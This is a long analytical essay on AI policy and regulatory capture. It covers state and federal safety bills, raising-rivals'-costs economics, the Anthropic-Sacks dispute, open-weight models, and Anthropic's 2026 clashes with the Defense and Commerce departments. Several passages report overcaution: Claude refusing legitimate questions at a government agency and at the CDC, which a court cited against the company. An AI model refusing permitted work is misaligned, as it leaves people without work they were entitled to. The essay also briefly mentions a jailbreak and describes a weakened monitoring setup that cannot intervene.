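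Anthropic had changed its position on pre-emption in about six weeks. The backlash probably contributed, and the election may have too. The election made a bill that overrode strong state laws much less likely to pass, so Anthropic gave up less by supporting a minimum standard in late November than it would have in October.

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called the same day for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". In September, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all agreed with an earlier essay by Amodei calling for slower development. These remarks don't show whether OpenAI, Google or xAI would accept FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE AI, because it is easier to agree that development should slow down than to support a bill that lets the commerce secretary stop it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg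 has signed a voluntary accord, as have the leaders of the other companies, but this doesn't show Meta's view of the three bills either.

### Voluntary commitments at the White House

Before that accord, the administration had set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House chose not to publish the final version. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported complaints from smaller AI companies. Transformer adds that the framework reportedly exempted open-weight models and discouraged companies from sharing a model with the government until shortly before its public release. Such a delay would make it harder for the government to spot dangers while a company was already using the model internally.

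On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that its controls work, and hire an outside auditor. An independent committee of each company's board would make sure that staff fix any problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements.

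The outside audits could increase safety work at companies that don't already use outside auditors. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company that hires an auditor to attack its models for three months and one that pays for a two-day review of its paperwork could both claim to have kept the promise. A White House task force later set a 31 December deadline for developers to hire auditors, which makes it easier to tell whether a company has hired one, but not whether the audit is any good.

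The accord might have served developers as a substitute for legislation, but its text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law, and members of Congress introduced stronger bills within ten weeks. Trump had his own reasons to prefer a voluntary agreement. When company leaders called for slower development in September, he questioned why an industry would ask for regulation that could bankrupt it, and he told reporters at the signing that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that the public could be at risk if a single company backed out of its promises.

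### Arguments for and against pre-emption

Companies that operate nationally have a reasonable case for one set of rules. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from online safety given by CCIA's president, Matt Schruers. Some laws require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it can collect to do so. He argued that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses.

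The argument is weaker for frontier safety laws. There are only a few, they resemble each other, and their main duties fall on companies with very large revenues. They do create some duplication. If a model caused a serious incident, its developer might have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, using different forms. The second report would take staff time and probably do nothing for safety. Congress could let developers file a single report to satisfy every state, without weakening any other state rule.

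CCIA also estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About 94 percent of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging the cost of making five or six developers publish safety plans.

Even a uniform rule might raise costs without improving safety. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, warned that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A developer could then spend millions on audits that found nothing. This is a good argument for setting standards for auditors, as the original FRONTIER Act would have done through licensing, but not for overriding state laws.

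Another concern is competition with China. If a US rule delays American developers while Chinese ones continue, the US lead could shrink, and less careful companies might be the first to build dangerous systems. This argument is stronger for some rules than for others. Publishing a safety plan shouldn't delay a model by much, but Amodei described even a six-week delay as very substantial when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He proposes tightening controls on chip exports to China to give American companies more time to be careful. Nvidia has lobbied against such controls. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

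AI rules can also become outdated quickly. A legislature that required particular tests in 2024 might have missed the dangers of AI agents working in large groups. But pre-emption can make this problem worse, because it prevents states from responding to new dangers while Congress is slow to act. Fiefia said of the proposed three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". An agency that can update standards could solve much of the problem, although a company that distrusts the government may not want an agency to have so much discretion.

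Letting states go beyond a federal minimum protects stronger state laws but leaves companies with several sets of rules. It could also cause disputes over which law is stronger. If federal law required a detailed incident report within 15 days and a state required a brief one within 72 hours, a court might struggle to decide which rule protected people better. Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own.

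Federal pre-emption of state laws would be easiest to justify if the federal law required at least as much safety work as the laws it replaced and an agency could update its requirements. The 2025 moratorium met neither condition. The June 2026 draft required more auditing than California or New York, but both the audit requirement and the pre-emption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

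### Which changes were regulatory capture

Regulatory capture requires industry influence to produce a policy outcome against the public interest. Several well-known campaigns don't meet this definition because they didn't produce the outcome the companies wanted. The Senate rejected the moratorium, the EU kept binding duties for general-purpose models, and Anthropic's draft has not become law. Anthropic did win changes to SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill, so they never took effect.

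The veto can't be judged with confidence. The bill would have required more safety work than California law does now, so the public may well have lost out. But influential members of Newsom's own party also opposed the bill, so developers can't be given all the credit or blame for his decision. Nor can they be given all of it for the removal of audits from SB 53. Emails and notes from the final negotiations might show who asked legislators to remove them.

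The amendments to the RAISE Act come closest to meeting the test. They dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, a change with no obvious public benefit. The best defence is that "unreasonable" was vague enough to deter useful releases too, and that companies benefit from similar rules in two large states. The industry had campaigned against the stronger version, but Hochul might have weakened it anyway to match California or avoid a fight with Trump, so capture is plausible but not proven.

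The December 2025 executive order seems likely to have harmed the public interest in safety, because it pressured states without offering federal protections in return. Developers and investors had asked for pre-emption, but Trump already opposed most AI regulation, so it is unclear whether their lobbying changed the outcome. Outsiders cannot properly judge the testing framework because it is unpublished. If the White House released the final text, the draft that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw, and the companies' comments, researchers could at least check whether the companies' requests became policy.

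None of these cases clearly meets both parts of the test, partly because developers often worked against each other. Anthropic opposed the moratorium that Google and Meta supported, and Musk backed SB 1047 while OpenAI opposed it. Another reason is that the evidence about motives is poor, which also means that capture cannot be ruled out.

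## Strict rules that could shut out competitors

Most of the developers that tried to change safety rules in California, New York and Brussels wanted weaker ones. But Anthropic has supported several stricter rules, and OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed licences for powerful models in 2023. Critics suspect both companies of wanting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

### How a costly rule can be profitable

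A company can drive out competitors through predatory pricing, which means selling below cost until they close. A large company loses money faster than its smaller competitors this way because it sells more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that raising competitors' costs is often better. Competitors with higher costs produce less, so the company can raise its prices or win customers immediately, even if no competitor leaves the market. For example, a mandatory product standard might exclude competitors while costing a dominant company almost nothing.

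Usually the rule raises the dominant company's costs too. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the company still profits if the rule raises the market price by more than the company's own average cost. If the company keeps its output the same, the price rises by:

increase in competitors' marginal cost ÷ (1 + d/(s(1 − m)))

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy d percent less and competitors produce s percent more. The dominant company's market share is m.

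Suppose a rule adds $2 to competitors' cost for each unit of an AI service and 50 cents to the dominant company's. If the dominant company has half the market, customers' sensitivity to price (d) is 1 and the sensitivity of competitors' supply to price (s) is 2, the price rises by $1 and the dominant company makes an extra 50 cents per unit. If customers were four times as sensitive to price, the price would rise by only 40 cents and the company would make 10 cents less per unit than before the rule.

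This calculation assumes that the rule doesn't change demand. A safety standard that made customers trust AI more could leave them better off even at a higher price.

### Fixed costs and thresholds

Safety audits are often closer to a fixed cost, which stays the same however much a company sells. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs. A fixed cost doesn't make a competitor's next sale more expensive, so it mainly helps a dominant company by forcing competitors to close or deterring new ones from entering the market.

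If a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on the rule, while a company with $50 million spends 40 percent. If the small company had been making $10 million in profit, it would probably close. Even if the large company then took over all $50 million of sales and kept 30 percent as profit, it would earn $15 million, less than the $20 million the rule costs it. The large company would gain only if the rule excluded several small competitors, or one that would have become large.

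Exempting small companies changes the result, and so does charging companies in proportion to their revenue. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue.

| Annual revenue | Every company pays $20 million | Only companies above $500 million pay $20 million | Every company pays a 0.1 percent levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0% | 0.1% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

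The exemption protects the smallest company, but the medium-sized one still pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. A company just below the threshold also has a reason to stay there, since one more sale could cost it $20 million. A levy to fund government testing would avoid both problems, and the largest company would still pay $20 million.

Some laws instead cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold will cover more and more small companies as the technology advances. If computing became 30 percent cheaper each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $24 million in four years. Ball would rather regulate the companies at the frontier than individual models.

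Legislators could also raise the threshold regularly, but large developers can take advantage of that. Wei and colleagues heard that companies had tried to raise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act, which would have narrowed the definition of an advanced model. A higher threshold might protect start-ups or exempt a large company's dangerous model.

Start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the burden of compliance, according to Lawfare. One possible reason is that large customers might demand the same safety documents from all suppliers, even exempt ones.

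### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with different motives can support the same rule. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day.

Yandle argued that such coalitions are more successful than either group alone. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and they help enforce it. The bootleggers can lobby quietly. The two groups don't need to cooperate or even talk, although businesses sometimes fund the campaigners. The theory is a useful way to think about coalitions, but researchers haven't tested it systematically.

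An AI company can be both bootlegger and Baptist. Its staff may sincerely fear that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, and the company may profit if a law requiring testing deters competitors. Evidence of the profit motive doesn't show that the fear is insincere or that the law is bad.

Yandle's theory also suggests that the coalition will choose a worse rule than necessary. A Sunday tax on alcohol might have reduced drinking as much as a ban, without enriching bootleggers. Similarly, if a levy and a fixed fee would pay for the same AI tests, a company that insists on the fixed fee probably has other motives besides safety.

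### The licensing dispute

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licences. He added that the rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

Supporters of open models objected. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said licences for training would concentrate power in a few companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leaders of rival labs of using fear to win regulation that would keep AI under their control. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's theory to AI and said the bootleggers were company leaders who wanted barriers to competition.

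The concern that licensing could shut out competitors is a good one. A licensing system lets officials keep a company out of the market entirely, however good its product, and officials who depend on existing developers for technical advice may use that power badly. How much Altman's proposal would have hurt competition depends on where the agency set the threshold for requiring a licence, which he left open.

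OpenAI's later behaviour doesn't fit well with a plan to exclude small companies through strict rules. It opposed California's SB 1047, whose $100 million threshold would have exempted most start-ups. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred a single federal regulator, or it may have been more supportive of regulation before there was a detailed bill. Congress never created the proposed licensing agency, so the proposal did not result in regulatory capture.

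### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

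Dario Amodei (2025) answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption in California's SB 53 for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said it made no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, since it had tens of thousands of them as customers.

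SB 53's exemption is a much better defence against the charge of shutting out competitors than the fact that Anthropic has start-ups as customers. Anthropic benefits from start-ups that build products on its models, but not from those that train competing models, and a rule could help the first kind while excluding the second. The exemption protects both kinds until they become large.

Sacks's claim about state regulation was exaggerated. Legislators introduced more than a thousand state AI bills in 2025, but in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei lists only three state laws that Anthropic helped to pass, one of them in 2026. Sriram Krishnan, a White House colleague of Sacks, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). That is a reasonable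 concern about democracy, but it doesn't show that the law protects Anthropic from competition.

*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. In response to criticism from another investor, Gavin Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He also argued that AI tends to concentrate economic power even without regulation, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. Sacks then warned that a regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China.

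Sacks's argument is weaker for frontier models because the computing needed to train them already costs so much. If a new competitor needs $1 billion to train one, a $20 million test adds only 2 percent to the cost. The argument is stronger when approval is slow or unpredictable, since investors may refuse to risk $1 billion on a model that officials might never approve.

### Slower development and the charge of a cartel

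According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits. He made the request in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 essay calling for slower development. Antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Felstead had already warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that it might prevent a coordinated pause.

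Sacks responded that Anthropic should stop pretending it needed the law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that burdensome rules would protect established companies from newcomers and open models. The support of the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind makes it less likely that Amodei was trying to gain an advantage over them. But the charge could still be true, because all four companies could benefit from excluding other competitors.

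Whether slower development would exclude anyone depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a smaller company is four months behind. If a rule halves the speed of the leading companies but doesn't apply to the smaller one, the smaller company will catch up in eight months. If the rule halves everyone's speed, the smaller company will stay behind and need eight months instead of four to reach the leaders' current level. An antitrust waiver limited to safety measures, with government officials present and no discussion of prices or customers, would reduce the danger of a cartel but not remove it, because a limit on development can itself protect profits.

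### Open-weight models

Open-weight models compete with the paid services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a much lower cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies, but not Anthropic, then signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

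Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they, like Anthropic, depend on selling access to closed models. Their signatures make Anthropic look more protectionist, but signing a letter requires little of a company. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in organising the letter, because people need chips to run open models too.

Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban. In a post published by Anthropic, he acknowledged that a ban on American businesses using these models would protect US developers from competition and said it would do nothing to stop criminals. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exemptions for less capable ones.

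A rule that applies the same test to every model can still affect some developers more than others. If a model must keep its safeguards even after someone tampers with it, a closed model might pass while an open one fails, because anyone who downloads the open model can retrain it. The rule would then effectively ban capable open models. That could be justified if the models would help people make pandemic viruses, since developers can't recall a model after releasing it, but it would be much harder to justify if the only danger were spam.

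### What its preferred rules would cost Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a computing threshold, stronger security, and government power to block dangerous releases. The tests themselves would be cheap for Anthropic. Kahn reports that its annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August, so $20 million was less than three hours' revenue.

Delays would cost far more. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent, releasing it a month late would cost the company about $540 million in sales. The loss would be smaller if OpenAI and Google had to wait too, because customers would have fewer alternatives. Blocking the release could cost much more than delaying it.

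Anthropic has been least consistent about the government's power to block models, an expensive part of its proposals. Its October draft bill required the government to go to court before blocking a model, which would have made a costly refusal less likely. A month later, Amodei supported a much stronger blocking power.

The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column mostly written, its author says, by Anthropic's model Claude, argues that audits suit Anthropic because their cost is fixed, whereas the cost of liability grows with the harm a product causes. The column criticises Amodei's September essay for not mentioning product liability. But Anthropic (2026) had already proposed in June that following federal rules should not give developers immunity from state liability law. Amodei repeated this in November, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing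 the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company that only wanted a barrier to entry would have had good reason to ask for immunity in return for audits.

A company's warnings about AI can also lead to rules it doesn't want. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics blamed the company's warnings. If the critics were right, the warnings were a risky way to seek protection from competitors, though a company could still try this and misjudge the risk.

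### When opponents of regulation allege capture

People can use an accusation of capture to block a rule that would cost them money. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies' accusations are sincere, including statements by Andreessen, Delangue and LeCun. Most of the experts they interviewed worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, not to overly strict ones.

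The accusation appeals to companies because it lets them oppose regulation while appearing to oppose corporate power. A chip maker won't get much sympathy by saying that a law will reduce its sales, but if it says the law will help a few giant companies crush start-ups, it may win over people who dislike large companies, including those who would otherwise want regulation.

But the critics' interests don't make them wrong either. A venture capitalist who invests in start-ups has a financial reason to notice barriers to entry, and may find real ones. It is better to ask what change to the rule would satisfy the critic. A critic worried about small companies should be willing to consider exemptions or a levy in proportion to revenue. Sacks objected to any regulatory agency for AI, so his disagreement with Anthropic goes well beyond barriers to entry.

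Some loss of competition may be worth accepting. Kahn compares AI rules to food safety rules, which are probably easier for large restaurant chains to follow. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and customers are better off with the rules. Competition would be harder to preserve in AI, where far fewer companies can afford to enter, but the comparison shows why harm to some competitors isn't enough to establish capture.

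### Effects on safety work

Protection from competition could increase safety spending. A company with secure profits can afford research that takes years to produce anything useful, and it may be less tempted to cut testing short so that it can release a model before a rival. A legal way for companies to share safety findings could also prevent duplicated work. Ball suggests that a government body or another third party could arrange this, because direct cooperation might break antitrust law.

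However, a company with higher profits doesn't have to spend more on safety. It could give the money to shareholders or buy more chips. It would also face less pressure from customers who wanted a safer product, because they would have fewer competitors to switch to.

Excluding competitors also removes whatever safety work they were doing. If five companies each spend $200 million on safety and a rule drives out two, the other three must each spend about $333 million to keep the total the same. Some of the lost spending may have duplicated experiments at other companies, but different teams can also catch each other's mistakes.

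Outside researchers could lose even more if the rule restricts open models. Someone who wants to study what happens inside a model while it deceives a user needs access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers of closed models rarely give outsiders this access. Researchers could still use older open models, but those might not behave like the latest ones. A law could require developers to give vetted researchers secure access, which would preserve much of the research without letting criminals download the model. The developers would have some say over who could study their mistakes, unless an independent body chose the researchers.

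No one has reliably estimated any of these effects for AI, so it would be a mistake to support a barrier to entry because of the safety spending it might produce. A law that directly requires the safety work is a less risky choice.

### How to tell whether support is sincere

A company's support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity if the rule mainly binds the company itself. SB 53 binds Anthropic more than it binds start-ups, so it passes this test with respect to them. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it. Anthropic's support is weaker evidence with respect to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the law also covers. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so a duty to publish one added little to its work and could have added more to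 a less careful rival's.

It is therefore worth checking whether the rule requires something the company doesn't already do. For example, the mandatory waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would be a real change for Anthropic, whose own planned trial is much shorter.

The American Conservative points out that Amodei already asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller. That makes it harder to argue that he adopted his position to defend a large market share, though he may have expected to have one eventually.

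Costly decisions outside politics are also evidence of a company's motives. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's draft bill. Amodei listed choices that he said had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included $500 billion of computing deals and Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough, even if other developers kept going. Both lists are selective, and a company can be sincere about one risk and self-interested about another.

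Private lobbying may be more revealing than any public statement, because a company doesn't expect the public to see it. The public learned of Anthropic's October draft only through a leak. Congress could require companies to publish any bill text they give its members, so that outsiders could compare it with the companies' public statements.

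## Government contracts and dependence on the state

A government contract benefits only the company that wins it, while a weaker safety law benefits every developer. The contract also makes the government a customer of a company it may need to regulate.

Only part of the income from a contract is rent, since the rest covers the cost of doing the work. But the contract may be worth more to the developer than that rent, because it could lead to larger contracts or reassure private customers about the developer's security.

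A government normally has to apply the same rule to every company it regulates, but as a customer it can ask one supplier for almost anything and buy elsewhere if the supplier refuses. It can also back up its demands with powers that no private customer has, as Anthropic found in 2026.

### From clearance to renewal

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), the department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it the Top Secret clearance it needed to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude also gained the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified government work. Preparing for such checks can lead a developer to invest in security that makes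 its models harder to steal. The wait also helps developers that already have clearance, since a new competitor could spend a year and a half without classified work.

After clearance and the award of a contract, the developer adapts its model. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that makes it follow human intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has much weaker monitoring. The monitoring records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The military's usage policy also allows some uses that the commercial policy forbids, including offensive cyber operations.

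Some loosening makes sense, because an analyst studying a foreign weapons programme needs answers that a member of the public shouldn't get. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But if a government employee misuses Claude Gov, Anthropic may never find out and learn from the incident.

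The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents covering Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through a lawsuit. One document showed that the military wanted a customised version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that this was an early draft and that the final contract left out the phrase. However, The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those released was marked as a draft.

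The military and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. The government could strengthen safety by refusing to buy a model that fails. It can also change the terms when it amends or renews a contract. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Because the clause goes into every contract, it works much like a rule for the whole industry, although Congress never voted on it.

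### What the contracts are worth

In June and July 2025 the Defense Department made awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). The department may spend up to that amount on each award but has not committed to doing so. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) explains that the four companies compete for individual pieces of work, called task orders, so one of them could earn far less than $200 million.

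The department's actual spending on these awards is hard to determine. The journalist Jack Poulson points out that this type of agreement is exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website. The same exemption helped obscure a $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command.

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, but the government had committed only $7.2 billion, or about 8 percent. The Defense Department accounted for almost 99 percent of the potential value. Most of these contracts are not with frontier developers, so the 8 percent can't be used to estimate what OpenAI or Anthropic received.

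Civilian agencies got access to AI models for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI 42 cents.

The developers presumably hoped that agencies would come to depend on their products and pay more later. But when President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, several blocked it within days, so they were apparently less dependent than the developers may have hoped. The Defense Department allowed itself six months, which suggests that a sudden change would have been much harder there.

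Even the military awards are small compared with the developers' revenue. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, so the full $200 million, spread over two years, was worth little more than one day's sales. A company that size does not need to give up its safety limits for the money in such a contract, and losing other customers is a much greater threat to it.

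### The dispute over military use

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare autonomously and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department held that elected leaders and the law, not a private company, should set the limits on military operations.

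Both arguments have some force. A developer knows better than its customer how its model fails, but a general can't plan an operation that depends on a supplier's permission. One official later claimed that Anthropic had suggested the department could call it in real time to request an exception, which would be a poor arrangement in a war. But the limits were only written terms, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and couldn't shut down a model once the military had installed it.

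On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the department's chief negotiator emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

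The ban on contractors was potentially far more expensive for Anthropic than losing the contract. Anthropic feared that the measures together would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

A threat like this raises the expected cost of keeping a safety limit. Suppose a contract earns a developer $20 million a year in profit and a government-wide sanction would cost it $1 billion. If the worst outcome is losing the contract, refusing the government's terms costs $20 million. Adding a 5 percent chance of the sanction raises the expected cost to $70 million.

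### What rivals did

On the same day that Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the military's classified network. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. These terms sound very similar to Anthropic's limits. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

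After a public backlash, OpenAI and the department agreed to add more protections against surveillance, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he was "not confident in the language at all", though he was not a neutral judge because he co-founded Public First, which receives money from Anthropic. The backlash led OpenAI to seek tighter terms, which suggests that public attention can partly offset the government's bargaining power.

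On 1 May the department announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies' products would be available on GenAI.mil. Anthropic's exclusion therefore left more of the military market to its competitors. Employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade groups.

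### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that the first law, written to deal with sabotage by adversaries, did not cover the company's conduct. The department could choose another supplier, but it could not impose a boycott on Anthropic.

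The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result under the second law, upholding the department's decision by two votes to one on 25 September. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The judges considered it reasonable to fear that a refusal during a military operation could cost lives.

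This reasoning could affect safety work at other developers too. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the government could call any of them a risk on the same grounds. A developer that wanted to protect its defence business would then have a reason to train its models to refuse less. It would be better for the military to test exactly when a model refuses and then decide whether to use it. The military already tests Claude before approving it, and Lin noted that the government did not address in its evidence why those tests would not be enough to find hidden biases.

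For now, the Defense Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can use it, and contractors can use it in their other business. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

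### The restrictions on Fable and Mythos

The government used a different power against Anthropic on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department wrote to the company requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut down both models for everyone.

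According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. US and British government testers had helped examine Fable's safeguards before its release.

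The Commerce Department's legal authority was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the department had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control such access, which suggests that it did not already have the power. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but Anthropic complied at once. The government could therefore stop a widely used model within hours, without first persuading a court that the order was lawful.

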